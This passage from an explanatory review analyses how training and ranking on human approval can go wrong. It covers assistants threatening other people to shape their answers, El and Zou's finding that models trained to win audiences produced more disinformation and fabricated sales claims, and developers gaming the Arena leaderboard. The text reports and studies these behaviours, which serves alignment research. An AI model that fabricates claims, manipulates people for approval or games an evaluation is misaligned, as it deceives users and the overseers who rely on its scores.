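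A team that makes the threat does better than in the first outcome, but not better than in the last. To reach the last outcome, Ward and colleagues propose a shared-value prior, a built-in assumption that people want similar things. In the game, the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by at most 1/18. If the people then name different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other below it, so both must be within 1/18 of 1/2. Making 90 of one type beats making 50 of each only if a person's weight on that type exceeds 5/9, which is 1/2 + 1/18. Both assistants can therefore infer that an even mix is at least as good. Each team now gets useful information from the other's honest answer, which a threat would destroy.

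If the assumption is false, the assistant may still refrain from making threats, but this leaves its own team worse off. With a θ of 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other, a successful threat would be worth 162 to the team that made it, while the even mix would still be worth 100. The designer of that team's assistant would then have a reason to drop the assumption. Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it, since assistants can learn more about their own goals from watching other people. They also list several drawbacks. An assistant already certain of its goal gains little by observing others, influencing people may be worth more than learning from them, and an assistant that values information too highly might interrogate people to get it.

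The game is a worked example, without an experiment or a general theorem. It adds another source of misreporting, which better raters could not remove because the threatened person already knows their preference and sees everything relevant, but has a good reason to hide that preference from their own assistant.

### Competing for an audience

Systems that compete for the same raters can affect each other's training without making threats. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) models two populations of AI systems that adopt whatever behaviour a judge rewards. When one system is aligned and the other is misaligned, the judge picks the aligned one except for occasional errors. When both behave alike, the judge chooses according to taste. With a neutral judge, both populations become aligned.

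Suppose instead that the judge mistakenly picks a misaligned system over an aligned one 10% of the time and, when both are aligned, picks the first system only 5% of the time. The first system then wins more often by being misaligned (10% of the time rather than 5%). Mattsson concludes that a biased judge trains one population to be misaligned while the other stays aligned. This follows if the judge favours the second system only when both are aligned. If the judge favours it just as strongly when both are misaligned, the stated payoffs imply an endless cycle, because the second system wins 95% of the time by copying the first's misalignment and only 90% by staying aligned. In both cases the bias has to be extreme, since a first system that won even 15% of contests between aligned systems would have no reason to become misaligned.

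In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who read two messages and chose one. Some training runs taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. Others, using a method called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A more capable model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content.

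In the paper's headline figures, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Candidates' vote share grew by 4.9%, while populist rhetoric in their statements rose by 12.5% and disinformation by 22.3%. Social media posts drew 7.5% more engagement, while disinformation in them rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

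The gains are in percentage points of the win rate against the untrained model, while the increases in harm are relative to rates that were often very low. The sales and election figures also combine different training runs. The next table shows how harmful content changed in the run with the largest gain in each setting.

| Setting and run | Gain in win rate | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
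|---|---|---|
| Sales: Llama, imitation only | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Elections: Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; harmful encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |

The evidence that misrepresentation rose in the sales pitches is weak. The 14% rise comes from Llama's run with text feedback, where misrepresentation went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times on each model. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's, so two of the three results were the same for both models. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, is much larger than the variation between checks.

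Other results are mixed. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, falling from 7.78% to 5.53% under text feedback. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general risk from training on approval than for any specific estimate of how much honesty falls as approval rises.

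In one test, people compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training with text feedback. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. This was close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the trained model's advantage carried over to real people. The test did not show whether people preferred the false claims, because the trained pitches also differed in style and only a few contained misrepresentations.

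The audience is in a similar position to the raters who saw only a log. Its members read the messages but not the product descriptions or news articles behind them. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A reader who cannot check the claim may find the pitch more informative, in which case training rewards the fabrication. El and Zou note that real users could punish fabrications they recognise from their own knowledge, and suggest repeating the experiment with real feedback.

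Competition itself may have contributed little. During training, the audience chose between messages written by the same model, much as raters do in ordinary RLHF, so a company with no competitors could produce the same effects. Competition would matter more if it pushed developers to train harder on approval, as when they tune their models to a public vote, or to drop safeguards that reduce approval. The experiment held both the strength of training and the safeguards fixed.

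## Public voting platforms where users and developers respond to the ranking

Developers can also tune their models to a real public vote. The best-known is on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and their votes produce a ranking. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. It is now a company, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reports that AI labs are among the customers, so Arena sells to companies whose models it ranks.

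A high rank is good publicity, so voters who recognise a model may vote for it to help its developer. Developers, in turn, choose what to submit based on earlier votes.

### One score for each model

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers, and only votes cast before that point count. Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry fit. Reward models use the same formula, but they score each answer to each prompt, while Arena's main ranking gives each language model one score across all prompts. The score of a model that writes excellent code and poor verse therefore depends on how often visitors ask for each.

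Arena uses the scale of chess ratings, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A reward gap of 1 is about 174 points on Arena's scale. In the ranking for 12–18 October 2026, published in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, and the tenth model had 1494. Leaving ties aside, the leader would beat the second model 52.6% of the time and the tenth 54.4%, so small biases can reorder the top of the list.

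Researchers can train a reward model on the votes but not on the scores alone, because only the votes show which of two answers to a prompt a voter preferred. Arena has released some of its votes, including a set of about 55,000 on answers from 64 models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that researchers have used data from such platforms to train and evaluate reward models. A bias in the votes can therefore affect reward models as well as the ranking.

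### Publishing the best of several variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the platform using about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site showed them too rarely. The team found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

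Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a developer submits ten copies of a model whose true score is 1500, and each copy gets 1,000 votes. In the October 2026 coding ranking, a model with 911 votes had a margin of error of 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest of ten independent normal draws averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1515. The extra 15 points are almost as large as the gap between the first and second models.

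| Identical variants tested | Expected inflation with 1,000 votes each | With 5,000 votes each | With 1,000 votes each, then 4,000 more for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 27 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 50 | 22 | 10 | 4 |

New votes for the published variant reduce the inflation more effectively because they were not used to select it. The inflation falls in proportion to the old votes' share of the total, and would disappear if Arena discarded the old votes.

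The main dispute was over the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives its simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among them, more than twice the distance between first and tenth place in October 2026. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives 13 for that case.

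Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. Both sides can be right, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that difference may have been real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and selecting a variant that voters truly prefer does raise the true score of the published model.

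The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in force since March 2024, said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the existing version had not made this clear.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, a privately tested model carries a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. They had also called for a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published. The policy still allows multiple variants, subject to capacity, and Arena shares their results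 only with the developer. Arena also reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores, but this does not correct for developers choosing which scores to publish.

Selective publication doesn't necessarily harm a reward model trained on the votes. If the votes on all ten variants stay in the data, the scores that are too high by chance offset those that are too low.

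### Learning what Arena's voters like

Developers who test many models also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the platform's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving many out. The published paper attributes a further 8.9% to fully open-source models, bringing its total for open models to 38.6%, which is 2.3 percentage points below LMArena's figure.

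Arena data help because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, the copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The Arena data did not raise their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

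An improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about human votes, because a language model judged the ArenaHard answers. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still overstate the gain of a model trained to do well on similar prompts. The experiment shows that Arena data help a model on Arena-like prompts, but not how many points the data would add in the live ranking.

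Whether such training is a distortion depends on whom the developer wants to please. LMArena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is positive if testing and data help models fit the preferences of millions of people. But those people's prompts are not typical of all uses. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

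A developer can also tune one version of a model to win votes and release another. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that any model ranked before its public release is identical to the version they release.

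*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this contest as a game between an evaluator and a developer, each of whom knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might appear.

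Each round of testing, however, reveals some of the tasks. Suppose that |F| tasks matter, that the developer has seen m draws, and that B is the most by which any task's score can differ between models. If the developer's initial beliefs match society's priorities, the loss to society is at most

4B × m / (m + |F|)

The loss cannot exceed B, so the formula is informative only while m is less than a third of |F|. With 1,000 tasks and 10 draws a week, it stops being informative after about 33 weeks. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep adding new kinds of task. Arena's visitors do this to some extent. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But a developer who receives a fifth of the data can follow such changes more closely than one who receives almost none.

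### Votes for a company's sake

Arena hides the models' names so that visitors judge only the answers. Suppose 5% of voters still recognise one of two equally good models and always vote for it, while the rest split evenly. That model then wins 52.5% of the time, a gap of 0.10 in log-odds, or 17 points, which is nearly the gap between first and second place in October 2026. A reward model trained on the same votes would also learn to give higher scores to answers with that model's distinguishing features. With λ = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of such answers by 2.7.

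If the other model has as many loyal voters, the two groups' votes cancel out, as in the tug-of-war over an average. If either group then stops, the other gains an advantage. When one model is better, equal groups of loyal voters shrink its lead, as random errors would.

Organised groups could change a model's rank by coordinating their votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding coordinated votes to an offline copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 added votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. Models near the bottom needed about 30% as many because they had fewer genuine votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found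 in simulations that hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

These figures describe what could happen without effective defences. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote, looked for unusual voting patterns and discarded votes where an answer named the model that wrote it. While working with the researchers, it began adding logins and further checks that voters are human. Huang and colleagues conclude that such measures make an attack much more expensive but cannot stop an organisation that hires enough people. Requiring a login may also change what honest visitors are willing to ask.

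The ranking can be fragile even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two particular votes out of 57,477 from an older Arena dataset changes which model comes first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so this measures how close the top two models were rather than how easily someone could cheat. Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of the votes in a similar dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they examined moved by five places. When the same share of votes instead favoured the model being examined, all three rose by four to nine places.

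### Filtering users by how often they pick the stronger model

Carelessness is hard to detect from disagreement alone. Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little despite clear guidelines. The researchers suggest instead comparing users' overall rankings of models, which may be more alike than their individual votes.

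*Users as Annotators* develops a similar idea for chatbot users who sometimes see two answers and click on the one they prefer. The developer generates the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, and a particular user has attentiveness η between 0 and 1, then

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

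With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model's answer 37 times in 50 on average, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The developer cannot separate η from μ using votes alone, because a user with η = 1 and μ = 0.6 picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, as does a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. The developer therefore estimates μ separately, for example by asking experts to label a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. Unlike Hao and Duan's accuracy weights, this method does not require a later outcome for each question.

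The researchers tested the filter on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to generate attentive choices and coin tosses to generate careless ones. They kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a language model on those users' choices. In four main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. When the same model generated both answers, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering.

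The leading models on Arena are almost equal, so it takes many votes between them to detect a careless voter. If a site compared only the models ranked first and tenth in October 2026, it would need about 1,400 votes from one person to tell whether they were voting carefully or at random, with a 5% chance of mistaking either kind of voter for the other. Pairs of very unequal models would reveal carelessness sooner, but would help less in finding the best of the leading models.

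The filter would probably miss a careful strategic voter, because its model of users includes only attention and chance. The next table shows the formula's results for several invented voters with μ = 0.74. The last column gives the value of η that best fits each voter's own choices.

| Voter | Expected picks of the stronger model in 50 comparisons | Estimated attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest, with typical tastes | 37 | 1 |
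| Tosses a coin | 25 | 0 |
| Careful and honest, except for 5 political questions where they vote for their side | 35.8 | 0.9 |
| Always votes for the stronger model out of loyalty | 50 | 1 |
| Always votes for the weaker model out of loyalty | 0 | 0 |
| Careful and honest, but prefers the weaker model's style 60% of the time | 20 | 0 |

The political voter passes the filter easily if the side an answer takes is unrelated to which model wrote it. Yet those five votes may be the only ones this person cast to steer the system. The filter removes people loyal to the weaker model, but it cannot distinguish them from honest users with unusual tastes, and it gives the top score to people loyal to the stronger model.

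Using the filter for a ranking would therefore favour the model the site already considered stronger, even if every voter were honest. Suppose 400 equally careful users each make 50 comparisons, and the site keeps the 80% who chose the stronger model most often. That model's win rate would rise from 74% to about 76%, which adds 20 rating points to its lead. Weighting users by estimated attentiveness instead of removing them would shift the ranking in the same direction.

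*Users as Annotators* also suggests giving attentive users credits or badges. Users who knew how the site measured attentiveness could then earn more by guessing which answer came from the stronger model and choosing it, regardless of which answer they preferred. They would have the same reason to misreport as raters who earn a bonus for matching their colleagues.
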